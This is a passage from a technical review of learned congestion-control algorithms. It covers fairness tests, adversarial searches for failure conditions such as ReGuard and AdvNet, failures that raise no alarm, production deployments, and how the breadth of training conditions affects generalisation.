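Jury was trained on links of 20 to 100 Mbps with base RTTs of 10 to 60 ms, buffers of 0.8 to 1.5 × BDP and random loss of up to 0.1%. It was then run in 60 tests, each with three flows starting 60 seconds apart, on links of 20 to 400 Mbps with RTTs of 20 to 150 ms and up to 0.3% loss. If the test values were uniformly distributed, only about 6% of these links would fall within the training range for both capacity and RTT.

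Jury's mean Jain's index was 0.94, the highest of the eight controllers tested, and its 5th percentile was 0.82. For two flows, an index of 0.82 means one got about 2.8 times as much throughput as the other, so Jury was still quite uneven in its worst runs. Some of this unevenness came from the time new flows needed to catch up, which was longer on fast links with long RTTs. In one plotted run at 350 Mbps, 150 ms and 0.2% loss, three Jury flows still reached similar shares. Five flows with RTTs of 70 to 210 ms also divided a 100 Mbps link almost equally.

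Orca was close behind, with a mean of 0.91, despite its poor results in the Sussex study. Tian and colleagues had retrained all the reinforcement-learning controllers on Jury's training links, with 2 to 10 competing flows. The retraining made the comparison fairer to Jury's competitors, but the results do not show how Jury would compare with the published version of Orca.

Jury's inputs may also help it handle route changes. The policy receives no minimum RTT, so a switch to a longer route appears as one sharp rise in RTT and then no further change. An outdated minimum therefore cannot cause the problem described for Orca and Astraea. Tian and colleagues report no test in which the base RTT changes during a connection, so this advantage is unconfirmed.

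The fairness argument does not extend to other controllers, because a Cubic flow does not follow Jury's formula. In tests on a 100 Mbps link, Jury took less capacity than Cubic, and Tian and colleagues give no guarantee for other conditions. They also question whether a controller should match Cubic in all conditions, since Cubic leaves capacity unused on a link with random losses and a controller that took no more than Cubic would do the same.

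The test results for Jury come from the team that built it. Mazilu and colleagues describe its design but did not test it. They list its code as not yet public, although Tian and colleagues give an address for the code in their paper. It is unclear whether any other group has tested Jury.

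## Searching for the conditions under which a controller fails

Most of the experiments so far used link conditions that researchers chose by hand or drew at random, so they could easily have missed the conditions in which a controller does worst. Since 2019, researchers have also built programs that search for such conditions. Each program proposes a sequence of link conditions, runs the controller on it, scores the outcome and uses the score to improve its next proposal. The choice of score matters because some links make every controller perform badly, and finding those links doesn't show a weakness specific to the controller being tested.

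### Hard links and avoidable failures

Suppose a 30-second test sets the link's capacity every second to one of ten values. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a computer running one test at a time completes only about a million a year. Hè and colleagues argue that nearly all randomly sampled sequences are also of little interest. Many are so easy that every controller does well, and in many others the link barely works and every controller does badly, so neither kind exposes a mistake that the controller could have avoided.

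A search for the lowest possible throughput has a similar problem, because the surest way to reduce throughput is to remove capacity. Chen and colleagues first let their search set any capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps at every step. The resulting traces kept jumping between the two extremes, which they considered unrealistic and uninformative. They then limited the average change between steps to 48 Mbps. This limit is loose, since two capacities drawn independently from the full range differ by about 32 Mbps on average.

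Their results under this limit show the difference between a link that is hard for all the controllers tested and a failure that a controller could have avoided. Orca's lowest utilisation, 83.5%, came on a trace that the search had produced against TCP Illinois, a hand-written controller that responds to both loss and delay. The best of the four hand-written controllers reached only 83.6% on that trace. On the trace produced against Orca itself, Orca used 85.5% of the capacity, but Illinois used 95.8% and kept a shorter queue. The second trace therefore exposes a weakness in Orca, even though Orca's utilisation was slightly higher on it than on the first.

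### Earlier search methods

*Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) looked for conditions in which a protocol performs badly although good performance is feasible. According to *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026), later work by an overlapping team, the 2019 search used reinforcement learning to maximise how far the protocol fell short of a model of optimal performance.

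*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search in a simulator for link traces on which a controller performs badly. The algorithm scores each trace in a population, then produces the next generation mainly by altering the most damaging ones. When searching for low throughput, it bases the score on average throughput in the slowest fifth of a run's time windows. Every trace can carry the same total number of packets, an average of 12 Mbps, so the search cannot succeed simply by removing capacity, even though the score includes no reference controller. A second mode keeps the link fixed and varies the competing traffic.

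CC-Fuzz found a sequence of losses and retransmissions after which the simulated BBR stalled permanently. It fixes the total capacity of each trace, but this doesn't exclude every unfair trace. For example, if most of the capacity arrives late in the run, almost any controller will have low throughput. Ray and Seshan proposed running several controllers on each trace to identify and reject the unfair ones, but left this for future work.

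AdvNet builds the comparison into its score:

score = (reference − target) / max(reference, target)

The target is the controller under test, and the reference can be another controller, an earlier version of the target, or the link's available capacity. With throughput as the measure, the score is 0.75 if the reference gets 80 Mbps and the target gets 20 Mbps. If both get 2 Mbps on a failing link, the score is 0. AdvNet also runs real Linux implementations over emulated links with capacities of 1 to 100 Mbps and latencies of 5 to 100 ms.

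Ahmed and colleagues compared this way of describing a link with CC-Fuzz's packet-by-packet description, using the same genetic algorithm and search time. When the search varied capacity and latency, it found a link on which BBR fell 79% short of the available throughput, compared with a largest shortfall of 14% using the packet-by-packet description. They attribute the difference to having fewer variables and to the changes in latency, which CC-Fuzz does not represent directly.

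Two emulated runs on the same link can give different results, so the trace with the highest score in a search often happened to score unusually high. Ahmed and colleagues found that such traces scored significantly lower on average when retested. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its time re-running the 25 best candidates, dropping the lower-scoring half after each round until only a few remain.

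AdvNet's tests covered only hand-written controllers. Each of the 17 single-path controllers in the Linux kernel did substantially worse than at least one of the others on some link. Whether the tests revealed a large weakness depended on which controller was used for comparison. When throughput and delay counted equally, BBR showed a large weakness against only 6 of the other 16.

Of the three methods, only CC-Fuzz searches for low raw performance, although Hè and colleagues describe all three that way. Their own system, ReGuard, developed at Princeton University, adds a reference that can differ between scenarios.

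### How ReGuard searches

In ReGuard, a scenario e is a sequence of link conditions, and J(controller; e) is the total reward that a controller can expect to collect in that scenario. Regret is the gap between the best reference and the controller under test:

R(e) = J(best reference; e) − J(controller; e)

Regret is large only when a reference does well and the controller under test does not. It is small on a link that barely works, where both have low totals, and on an easy link, where both have high totals.

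ReGuard looks for the scenario with the largest regret through two nested searches. The outer search, which uses reinforcement learning, builds the scenario one step at a time. At each step it observes the state of the connection, sets the capacity for the next interval, and receives the resulting regret as its reward. In some configurations it also sets delay and loss. It chooses capacity on a logarithmic scale, so it examines slow links as finely as fast ones. If the range were 1 to 100 Mbps, for example, the middle of the scale would be 10 Mbps.

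The inner search runs BBR, Cubic and NewReno through the same scenario and uses the one with the highest total reward as the reference throughout. A sender that could switch to the best of the three at each moment might do better.

The comparison is valid only if every controller is tested under the same link conditions. Ahmed and colleagues decided against reinforcement learning for AdvNet because small timing differences between parallel runs gave the search mismatched information. Hè and colleagues dealt with this problem by extending Mahimahi, a network emulator, so that one program controls the four copies of the link described earlier. The program monitors each copy and discards a step if the copies are out of sync.

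In tests on a 1 Gbps link, Ahmed and colleagues found that running several emulations on one machine lowered throughput even when each had its own processor cores. If the same happened in ReGuard's parallel emulations and affected the controllers unequally, it would distort the measured regret.

### A lower limit on the worst case

Any regret that actually occurs in a permitted scenario is a lower limit on the worst-case regret. Hè and colleagues also prove that the worst-case regret can exceed the regret found by at most ε + δ. Here, ε is how far the outer search fell short of the largest gap it could have found with its references, and δ is how far the chosen reference falls short of the best possible one in the true worst-case scenario. If the search found a regret of 0.40, with ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.10, the worst-case regret would lie between 0.40 and 0.55.

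The theorem gives no values for ε or δ, and the proof does not guarantee that the outer search reaches any particular accuracy. The theorem therefore shows what could make the reported gap too small, but not how large the error could be. It also applies to expected rewards, whereas the emulator produces noisy measurements. A scenario selected for its high measured regret may therefore look worse than it is, as happened with AdvNet's traces.

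### Sage's performance gaps

Hè and colleagues report each gap as the percentage by which Sage's performance fell below the reference's:

| Scenarios | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| Normal traces | 1.7% |
| Random scenarios | 40.7% |
| Scenarios found by ReGuard | 63.8% |

The normal traces came from live Internet paths and cellular networks. The largest gap that ReGuard found was 70.2%.

Sage already had a large average gap on random scenarios, and none of the three other search methods in the comparison found a larger one for it, which complicates the argument against random sampling. This suggests that Sage's weaknesses cover a wide range of conditions, not just rare combinations. In tests on hand-written controllers, Ahmed and colleagues found that their genetic algorithm scored 23% higher on average than random sampling, and they concluded that a trained search is more effective. A directed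 search finds worse failures, but random scenarios better show how common failure is within the chosen range.

Hè and colleagues plot one scenario in which capacity falls abruptly from 150 to 5 Mbps. Both the new capacity and the size of the change were outside Sage's training range. Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11 and took 9.15 seconds to restore it to half its previous size. BBR restored its window to half its previous size in 0.05 seconds.

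BBR's faster recovery wasn't necessarily an advantage while the link was slow. Over the next second, its window averaged 1,097 packets, which would take about 2.6 seconds to cross a 5 Mbps link. The comparison is clearer when capacity returned to 150 Mbps after the longest 5 Mbps period in that run. BBR's window exceeded 1,000 packets within 0.95 seconds, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to exceed 100.

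In another scenario, a high-capacity link lost packets intermittently. BBR stayed near the link's capacity, while Sage's throughput was 94% lower.

### From lost throughput to a score gap

The 94% figure refers to throughput alone, whereas the gaps in the table use a score that also counts delay and loss:

score = 0.60 · rate + 0.25 · (base RTT / RTT) − 0.15 · loss

Here rate is the delivery rate divided by the link's capacity, and loss is the lost traffic divided by the capacity. A sender that fills the link without causing a queue or loss scores 0.85.

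The following invented values show how the two kinds of figure are related. The link is the earlier example of 100 Mbps with a base RTT of 40 ms.

| | BBR | Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | 95 Mbps | 5.7 Mbps |
| RTT | 50 ms | 40 ms |
| Lost traffic | 1 Mbps | 0.06 Mbps |
| Rate term | 0.570 | 0.034 |
| RTT term | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Loss term | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Score | 0.768 | 0.284 |

Sage's throughput is 94% lower than BBR's, but its score is only 63% lower. Nearly all of Sage's score comes from the RTT term, which is at its maximum because the link is almost idle and has no queue. If BBR's result stayed the same, a gap of 40.7% would correspond to Sage delivering about 34 Mbps with an empty queue.

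The RTT term also limits the size of this kind of gap, because a sender that leaves the link almost idle still scores about 0.25, which is 71% below the maximum of 0.85. The largest gap found for Sage, 70.2%, is close to that limit. If Sage was underusing an empty link in that scenario, it was delivering almost no data.

### Sage's response to packet loss

The 94% case differed in capacity, loss pattern and set-up from the Sussex experiment, which seems to contradict it. In the Sussex experiment, Sage withstood random loss of up to 5% while BBR's sending rate collapsed.

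The Sussex link had capacities of 1 to 100 Mbps and lost packets at random, at a rate that stayed the same for ten seconds. Hè and colleagues describe their link only as having high bandwidth and intermittent loss, but their emulator can concentrate losses in short bursts. A burst after a quiet period looks more like a buffer overflowing than a steady rate of loss does. Sage learned from hand-written controllers, many of which slow down when a buffer overflows, so it may respond more strongly to bursts. Neither team tested this explanation.

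BBR's behaviour also suggests that the loss differed between the Sussex and Princeton experiments. The Sussex team tested version 3, and the losses in their experiment often exceeded its 2% limit. BBR was hardly affected in the Princeton scenario, either because the loss was light enough for it to tolerate or because the test used version 1, which has no such limit.

ReGuard also measures failure differently from the Sussex experiment, using regret against reference controllers. Cubic and BBR both did badly in the Sussex experiment, so Sage's regret against them would have been small or even negative. Vivace did better than Sage there, but it is not among ReGuard's references, so on such a link ReGuard would miss throughput that Sage could have achieved. This is an example of the error δ. The outer search is also unlikely to propose links with heavy random loss, because it gets more reward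 from links on which BBR does well and Sage does not.

The two results are compatible because Sage can handle heavy random loss better than BBR and still do much worse than BBR on a link with lighter or more intermittent loss. Running both controllers on one emulated link, varying the loss pattern while keeping the average loss rate the same, would show how much the pattern matters.

### Worst cases for other controllers

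Hè and colleagues ran ReGuard's search against Sage but not against BBR or Cubic, so the results don't show that Sage is more fragile than the controllers in the reference set. Hand-written controllers can also have very large gaps. When AdvNet's score counted only throughput, BBR's gap was above 80% with every reference. Ahmed and colleagues traced this to a bug in how the Linux kernel handled packets that arrived out of order.

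Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of search against both learned and hand-written controllers. The table compares each controller's average use of the link on random traces with its lowest use on any trace the search produced.

| Controller | Random traces | Worst trace | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
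| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

The two learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, lost the least. This is good evidence against treating every learned controller as unusually fragile, but the search varied only the capacity, with the link delay fixed at 10 ms and the buffer always 2 × BDP. It therefore could not produce the jumps in base RTT that caused trouble for Orca in the Sussex experiments. LP's large loss is also partly intentional, since its designers meant it for background traffic that gives way to other flows.

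The size of any such gap depends on the conditions the tester permits. ReGuard's users set limits on these conditions, such as a cap on the loss rate or on how fast capacity may change. Wider limits can only increase the true worst-case gap or leave it unchanged. Hè and colleagues left fairness between flows to future work, so their preprint provides no evidence on how Sage's worst cases change when other flows share the link.

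Regret excludes scenarios in which no reference does well, but it can still include improbable ones. A sudden drop from 150 to 5 Mbps counts fully if BBR handles it better than Sage, even if such drops are rare on real networks. The 1.7% gap on normal traces is therefore a better guide to Sage's usual performance on similar paths, while the 63.8% gap shows how much Sage can lose under unfavourable conditions within the permitted range.

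## Why a failing controller raises no alarm

A learned controller can choose a badly wrong sending rate without any part of the system reporting a fault. The policy still returns a valid number in every interval, the sender applies it, and the software doesn't crash or print an error message. If the network drops packets, the sender retransmits them, so the receiver still gets an intact file. At 6 Mbps, a 1 GB file takes about 22 minutes to cross a link that could carry it in 80 seconds, but the transfer completes normally.

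### Unused capacity in Aurora's measurements

Suppose an Aurora sender uses 6 Mbps of the example link (100 Mbps, 40 ms), with no other traffic and no random loss. No queue forms, so latency stays constant. The latency gradient is therefore 0, and the latency ratio, which compares the current latency with the lowest so far, is 1. Every packet is acknowledged, so the sending ratio is also 1. A sender that exactly fills a 6 Mbps link without a queue would measure the same three values, even though it is sending at the best possible rate.

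| | 6 Mbps link | 100 Mbps link |
|---|---|---|
| Latency gradient at 6 Mbps | 0 | 0 |
| Latency ratio at 6 Mbps | 1 | 1 |
| Sending ratio at 6 Mbps | 1 | 1 |
| Unused capacity | None | 94 Mbps |
| Latency gradient after a rise to 6.15 Mbps | 0.025 | 0 |

Aurora's history of recent intervals adds no information while the rate stays constant, because the earlier intervals contain the same values. The two links produce different measurements only when the sender speeds up. A 2.5% increase, for example, starts a queue on the slow link but not on the fast one.

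A policy that speeds up in response to these readings will therefore find the spare capacity. Aurora evidently did this in its developers' tests, where it nearly filled links of up to 128 Mbps, so the example of a policy settling at 6 Mbps is hypothetical. But if a policy settled there, its measurements would not show the error.

An operator could not detect the error from a log of rewards either. With a latency of 40 ms, Aurora's formula gives about 4,960 points at 6 Mbps. That is close to the maximum on a 6 Mbps link but only 6% of the roughly 83,300 points available at 100 Mbps. Orca's reward is even less informative here because it compares throughput with the highest throughput observed, so a flow that had never exceeded 6 Mbps would receive the maximum score of 1 at that rate.

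When an outdated minimum RTT causes the failure, the measurements do look abnormal, but they resemble those of a long queue. To an engineer reading the log, the sender would appear to have slowed down because of congestion.

### A slow path or a mistaken controller

A goodput of 6 Mbps has several possible explanations. The link may be slow, other flows may be using it, the controller may be failing, or the application may have little data to send. Oracle ran into this last problem with bpftune, an open-source program that learns which hand-written congestion control algorithm to use for each remote host. Delivery rates varied too much between connections to be used for scoring the algorithms, because different services produce different kinds of traffic.

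Running a second controller over the same path makes it much easier to tell whether the controller or the link is causing low throughput. In the test by Hè and colleagues, Sage's throughput fell 94% below BBR's. Sage's result alone could have been due to a poor link, but BBR's showed that the link could carry far more. The comparison still misses unused capacity if both controllers perform badly, as Cubic and BBR did in the Sussex experiment with heavy random loss.

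### Harm to other flows

A sender that takes too much capacity records high goodput, so it looks successful in its own logs. The flows it displaces lose throughput, which looks like the effect of a slow path in their logs. If the flows belong to different organisations, each may have only its own measurements.

*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues) describes a learned controller that NVIDIA developed for network cards in data centres. It points out that a flow cannot estimate the system's current fairness because it receives signals only about itself. Jury partly overcomes this limitation by estimating a flow's own share from the effect of its rate changes, but that estimate does not show how the other flows divide the rest.

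A controller's failure may not show up in measurements of the whole link. In the Sussex test with four flows and a base RTT of 20 ms, Mazilu and colleagues found that every controller used most of the capacity, although Orca used somewhat less with the smallest buffer. But Orca's flows settled at clearly unequal rates.

Simulations by Tessler and colleagues show even more clearly that total use can stay high while fairness falls. Their fairness score is the slowest flow's rate as a percentage of the fastest flow's rate. In a 128-to-1 test, where many flows converge on one receiver, their controller used 92% of the capacity and scored 95 for fairness. In an 8,192-to-1 test, it still used 92%, but its fairness score fell to 29.

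The policy had trained only on ratios up to 8 to 1. At the largest scale it also had the shortest queue of the four controllers tested and was the only one to avoid packet loss. An operator who tracked only link use, delay and loss would have had good reason to prefer it, even though two of the three hand-written controllers were fairer.

### Averages that hide rare collapses

Suppose 990 of 1,000 transfers run at 95 Mbps and the other ten collapse to 6 Mbps. The average is 94.1 Mbps, less than 1% lower than without the collapses. Hè and colleagues argue that average results therefore cannot show whether there is a realistic network on which a controller does far worse than it could, or how much worse.

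A trial on Microsoft's video-calling service Teams shows how little an average can change. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned bandwidth estimator with the existing hand-written one over two weeks and more than 25 million calls.

| Measure | Hand-written estimator | Learned estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean audio quality score | 4.4701 | 4.4702 |
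| Mean video quality score | 4.1700 | 4.1721 |
| Poor calls, as a share of rated calls | 1.80% | 1.60% |

In this trial, the share of poor calls fell by 11.41%, while the mean quality scores hardly changed. An equally large increase in these rare calls could have been just as hard to notice in the means. The poor-call result came from calls that users chose to rate and had a p-value of 0.022, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. A service with far fewer calls probably could not have detected the change.

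### Tests that conceal failure

The choice of test can also hide a failure, for example when a single flow runs on a fixed link or on a live path without congestion. Mazilu and colleagues found a less obvious problem in Astraea's published configuration files, which turn on fair queueing at the emulated bottleneck. Fair queueing gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn. Suppose two flows send 90 and 60 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link. With one shared queue, they get about 60 and 40 Mbps, in proportion to what they send. With fair queueing, each gets 50 Mbps, and its surplus waits in its own queue. The network has made the shares equal, even though the senders still send at different rates.

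The Sussex experiments used a shared queue that drops packets when full. In the four-flow test at 20 ms, Astraea's flows settled quickly, but not always at equal shares, which contradicts the almost perfect sharing in the original results. Mazilu and colleagues believe that fair queueing explains the difference but say they cannot be certain. Running the original tests with and without fair queueing would test this directly. Astraea still shared bandwidth well in many of the Sussex tests, so its fairness did not come entirely from the queue.

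A broad set of tests can also miss rare failures. Khairy and colleagues tested the Teams estimator on 30 emulated network profiles, with 15 calls on each. Even on the profile where it compared worst with the hand-written estimator, its mean score was just 0.008 lower. Mean scores on 30 chosen profiles cannot rule out a collapse on another network or in an occasional call, though Khairy and colleagues conclude that the result guarantees safe deployment. For each training method, they also ran three saved versions of the model in this testbed and reported the best, which may make the results slightly optimistic.

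### Learned controllers in production

When Meta introduced mvfst-rl, a research platform for congestion control, it knew of no system based on reinforcement learning that had reached production. Production use has grown since then, and as of late 2026, Teams is the clearest documented case. Khairy and colleagues report that their estimator runs in the production service, which has millions of daily users. It estimates a call's available capacity every 60 ms, and the sender uses that estimate to set the call's audio and video bit rates.

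Microsoft trained the estimator offline on about a million recordings of real Teams calls. The hand-written estimator had controlled those calls, so the training data contain only the results of that estimator's choices. The reward was audio and video quality as predicted by models that Microsoft had built using human ratings. Real calls cover conditions that a simulator may omit, but the training still left out any condition that wasn't in the recordings.

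Meta (2024) describes a more limited use of learning, in which the outputs of models adjust a hand-written controller. The models classify a video call's network, for example by whether its packet losses are random, or predict congestion a few seconds ahead. If a model classifies losses as random, the controller holds its bit rate instead of reducing it, and it sends extra data so that the receiver can reconstruct missing packets. Meta reports fewer dropped connections and less frozen video in its deployment experiments.

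Oracle's bpftune makes an even narrower decision, since it only chooses among existing algorithms when a connection starts. In Oracle's benchmarks on a single machine, it raised throughput from 507 to 1,171 Mbps at 5% packet loss, mainly by choosing BBR. With no loss, throughput was about 6% lower with bpftune than without it. Oracle gives no adoption figures.

It is less clear whether data centres rely on learned controllers. Tessler and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA was turning their controller into a product for some of the world's largest data centres. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022) reports that researchers later converted the neural network into decision trees small enough for a network card's firmware and tested them in a live data centre with standard benchmark traffic. Neither paper shows that customers' ordinary traffic came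 to depend on the controller.

None of these accounts describes Aurora, Orca, Sage or Astraea in production, and none reports an incident caused by a learned controller. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, since the companies wrote the accounts mainly to present improvements, and an operator could easily mistake a failure that raises no alarm for a slow network. The claim that such failures occur in operation is therefore an inference from laboratory tests.

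### Monitoring a controller in use

Microsoft introduced its estimator in stages, starting with shadow mode, in which the new estimator runs while the existing system stays in control. Shadow mode can expose crashes, slow computation and implausible estimates without affecting calls, but it cannot show what would have happened if the sender had followed the new estimates, because the measurements come from traffic sent according to the old ones.

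The later trial assigned calls at random to one estimator or the other. Slow paths should then be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in call quality is probably due to the estimators. This comparison can show how the estimators differ across the service as a whole, but not which individual calls went wrong. The trial measured only Teams calls, so it would not have detected harm to other traffic on the same links.

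Oracle's program runs a similar comparison indefinitely. It picks the algorithm with the best score for a host, except on one connection in 20, when it picks at random. With four algorithms, each of the three lower-scoring ones gets about one connection in 80, which may be too few to detect a rare failure on a host with little traffic.

The score also might not reflect a collapse in throughput, because it combines the connection's lowest RTT with the highest delivery rate the algorithm has ever reached to that host. If a learned controller were one of the options and left a link almost idle, its RTT would be very low and its earlier record rate would still count.

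Meta can check some of its models directly. For example, it compares its congestion model's predictions for the next four seconds with what later happens. It can't check its classification of network types this way because the true type remains unknown. The congestion check is also imperfect, because a sender that slows down after a correct warning may prevent the congestion and make the warning look false. The check also relies on rising RTTs and lost packets, neither of which occurs on an underused link.

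An operator who controls the network has better information. Tessler and colleagues describe telemetry, in which a switch reports exactly how full its buffer is and how much of each link is in use. In the underuse example, such a report would show 94 Mbps unused, though the operator would still have to check that the application had more data to send. Telemetry requires specialised hardware, and a sender on the public Internet usually cannot see these reports.

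Jay and colleagues suggest detecting when network conditions differ greatly from those in training and then switching to a hand-written controller. Such a detector would need more information than Aurora's inputs. In the underuse example, those inputs are 0, 1 and 1, which also occurred in training because any sender that stays below the capacity of a loss-free link produces them.

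## Training on wider and harder conditions

If a policy fails on links that were missing from its training, the most direct remedy is to add such links and train again. However, a single set of weights must then produce suitable actions on slow and fast links and on short and long paths, and it may do worse on each kind than a policy trained for that kind alone. Training also takes longer and may never produce a good policy. The severity of these problems depends on which conditions the training range includes and how links are selected from it.

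### What a wider range costs

*TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013), which introduced Remy, gave early measurements of how the width of the design range affects performance. Remy's user specifies a design range of link speeds, delays and numbers of senders, a model of the traffic, and an objective that weighs throughput against delay. Remy then searches for the rules with the best average result, which takes one or two weeks of processor time. On a simulated 15 Mbps link with eight senders and an RTT of 150 ms, one set of rules achieved 1.7 times Cubic's median throughput with less than a third of its median queueing delay. More specific assumptions about the network improved the results when they were correct and harmed them when they were wrong. Rules designed for a tenfold variation in the network's properties still performed well.

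In *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) used Remy to measure how much performance rules lose when they are designed for a wider range of conditions, varying one network property at a time. They designed four sets of rules for link speeds that varied by factors of 2 (22 to 44 Mbps), 10, 100 and 1,000 (1 to 1,000 Mbps). On links of 22 to 44 Mbps, the widest rules came within 3% of the narrowest rules' throughput, but their queueing delay was 46% higher. The widest rules also matched or outperformed Cubic across the whole range. Sivaraman and colleagues call these results only weak evidence of a trade-off between breadth and performance.

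The number of senders mattered more than link speed. Rules designed for 1 to 100 senders came close to an ideal allocation over most of that range, but lost throughput when only a few senders were active. Rules designed for one or two senders caused long queues when 100 senders used them, or repeated losses if the buffer was finite. If every sender on a full link adds one packet to its window per round trip, the queue grows by two packets per round trip with two senders and by 100 with 100 senders. In their slides on the study, Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that designers can tolerate wrong assumptions about link speed but need precise ones about the number of senders.

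Preparing for competition with TCP also increased delay when no TCP flows were on the link, where rules designed to ignore TCP had 55% less queueing delay than rules designed to share with it. When TCP did compete, it left the rules that ignored it with too little bandwidth, while the TCP-aware rules got their fair share, with 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay. The network's layout mattered less. On a path with two bottlenecks, rules designed for one got 17% less throughput than rules designed for both.

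All these results come from simulation, and Remy's search does not guarantee the best possible rules. But they suggest that competing flows deserve more attention in training than they received for Aurora, Sage and Astraea. This is consistent with Orca becoming fairer after Jury's developers retrained it with competing flows, although they tested it on different links from those in the Sussex experiments.

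### Three kinds of learned rule on the same links

Remy's rules form a decision tree that divides the possible measurements into boxes and assigns each box one fixed action. The action changes the window and sets a minimum time between packets. A neural network or an ordinary program might generalise better from the same measurements. *Generalization in Learned Congestion Control* (Nguyen, Grant and Abraham, 2026), a student course project at Stanford University, compared all three.

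The students used Remy's simulator with two senders, an RTT of 150 ms and an unlimited queue, and varied only the link speed. They trained one tree at 15 Mbps and another on links of 4.7 to 47.4 Mbps. The neural network trained at 15 Mbps, with reinforcement learning. For the third method, a language model, GPT-5.3-codex, repeatedly rewrote a short program, and the students kept versions that improved on their predecessors. They scored each version at six speeds across the second tree's range. The final tests covered 99 speeds from 1 to 1,000 Mbps, with the score

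S = log₂(throughput / capacity) − log₂(delay / minimum RTT)

A score of 0 means a full link with no queue. Halving the throughput or doubling the delay lowers the score by 1. Because throughput and delay both enter the score as ratios, scores are comparable between slow and fast links.

None of the methods was best both inside and outside its training range. The tree trained at 15 Mbps scored highest at that speed. The neural network scored slightly lower there but slightly higher at nearby speeds. The tree trained on a wider range scored lower than the narrow tree at 15 Mbps but higher over the wider range as a whole. The evolved programs did worse at 15 Mbps and were erratic on slow links, but generalised very well to fast ones.

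One evolved program scored between −0.22 and −0.48 on links from 39 to 1,000 Mbps, while Remy's score fell to −1.88. A score of −0.22 corresponds to a delay of about 175 ms on a full link, or to using 86% of the capacity with no queue. The equivalents are 209 ms or 72% for −0.48, and 552 ms or 27% for −1.88. The students do not specify which Remy tree scored −1.88, but it was probably the one trained only at 15 Mbps. If so, the evolved program had the advantage of feedback from five other speeds.

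When the language model received only a score for 15 Mbps, it failed to improve on the starting programs in 15 rounds of rewriting. With separate scores for six speeds, it improved programs from all four kinds of starting point within three rounds. The students ran eight such evolutions, and all produced much the same design. Each program estimates the BDP by dividing the minimum RTT by the average time between arriving packets. With a minimum RTT of 150 ms and a packet every 0.1 ms, for example, the estimate is 1,500 packets. The program then uses the estimate to set the size of its window increases and paces packets according to the measured arrival rate. The same formulas work at any link speed, which probably helps explain the good results on fast links.

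These formulas also make every evolved program depend on the minimum RTT. A move to a longer route could therefore mislead these programs as it could Orca or Astraea, but the tests kept the base RTT at 150 ms. The students had limited computing power and trained only one tree or network for each training condition, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. They suggest that the lack of a clear winner may reflect a fundamental trade-off, but a comparison that varies only link speed is weak evidence for that, especially since the methods were also trained differently.

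### Why random sampling of a wide range trains poorly

The usual way to train a neural policy on a wide range of network conditions is to sample links from that range at random. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works using Aurora's training code. The full range included maximum capacities of 0.1 to 100 Mbps, minimum RTTs of 10 to 400 ms, random loss of up to 5% and queues of 2 to 200 packets. Capacity could also change during a run. This range was much more varied than Aurora's original training in most respects, though not in queue size. *GENET* also tested two smaller ranges, which spanned one ninth and one third of the full one.

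As the range of training links grew, the policy's average advantage over BBR shrank rapidly, although the test links came from the same range. The policy also did worse than BBR on a substantial fraction of the test links. Training had therefore not produced a good policy even for familiar kinds of links.

Xia and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. Each training update uses only about 20 to 50 links, so with a wide range, successive batches can differ greatly and push the weights in different directions. For example, if the queue size is drawn evenly from 2 to 200 packets, only about 4% of links have a queue of 10 packets or fewer. A batch of 30 links then has a 29% chance of containing none of these and a 34% chance of containing at least two. One update might therefore reward large increases in the sending rate and the next penalise them.

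Several differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the small performance loss that Sivaraman and colleagues found for a thousandfold range of link speeds. Remy scored its rules on their average performance over the whole design range, not on small changing batches, and the thousandfold experiment widened only the range of link speeds. Remy's objective also used the logarithm of throughput, so a 10% loss of throughput counted equally on every link. Aurora's reward is proportional to throughput, so the same 10% loss lowers the reward a thousand times as much at 100 Mbps as at 0.1 Mbps. Fast links may therefore have dominated Aurora's training. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

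Xia and colleagues also found that policies trained on a narrow range of conditions generalised poorly. A policy trained on Aurora's original range was competitive with BBR on new links from that range, but did much worse than BBR on recorded cellular and Ethernet traces. Policies trained on the cellular traces also did poorly on the Ethernet ones, and vice versa. Aurora had done well outside its training range in its developers' tests, but most of those tests used links with a fixed capacity.

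### Choosing links by the gap to a hand-written controller

Xia and colleagues' method, Genet, uses curriculum learning, which changes the mix of training examples as the policy improves. The difficulty is deciding which links to add. Choosing links because their capacity changes rapidly ignores other properties that may make a link hard, such as its queue. Choosing links on which hand-written controllers do badly may add links on which no controller could do well.

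Another option is to add training links on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. Xia and colleagues tested this on a video streaming policy, using two sets of capacity traces. Capacity changed every two seconds or less in the first set, and less often but by larger amounts in the second. The policy was further from the optimum on the first set, but training on that set barely helped and harmed performance on the second. Training on the second set improved performance on both.

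Genet therefore measures how far the policy falls behind a hand-written controller. For a configuration p, which specifies ranges for the link's properties, the gap is

Gap(p) = R(hand-written; p) − R(policy; p)

where R is the average reward over ten links generated from p. A large gap proves that a better result is possible, and the policy may be able to learn the behaviour that achieves it. This is close to the regret that ReGuard maximises, but Genet uses one reference controller where ReGuard takes the best of three.

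The rewards below are invented and show how the choice of measure affects the training.

| Link | Policy | Cubic | Best possible | Gap to best | Gap to Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity changes constantly | 20 | 22 | 80 | 60 | 2 |
| Capacity changes rarely | 50 | 75 | 90 | 40 | 25 |
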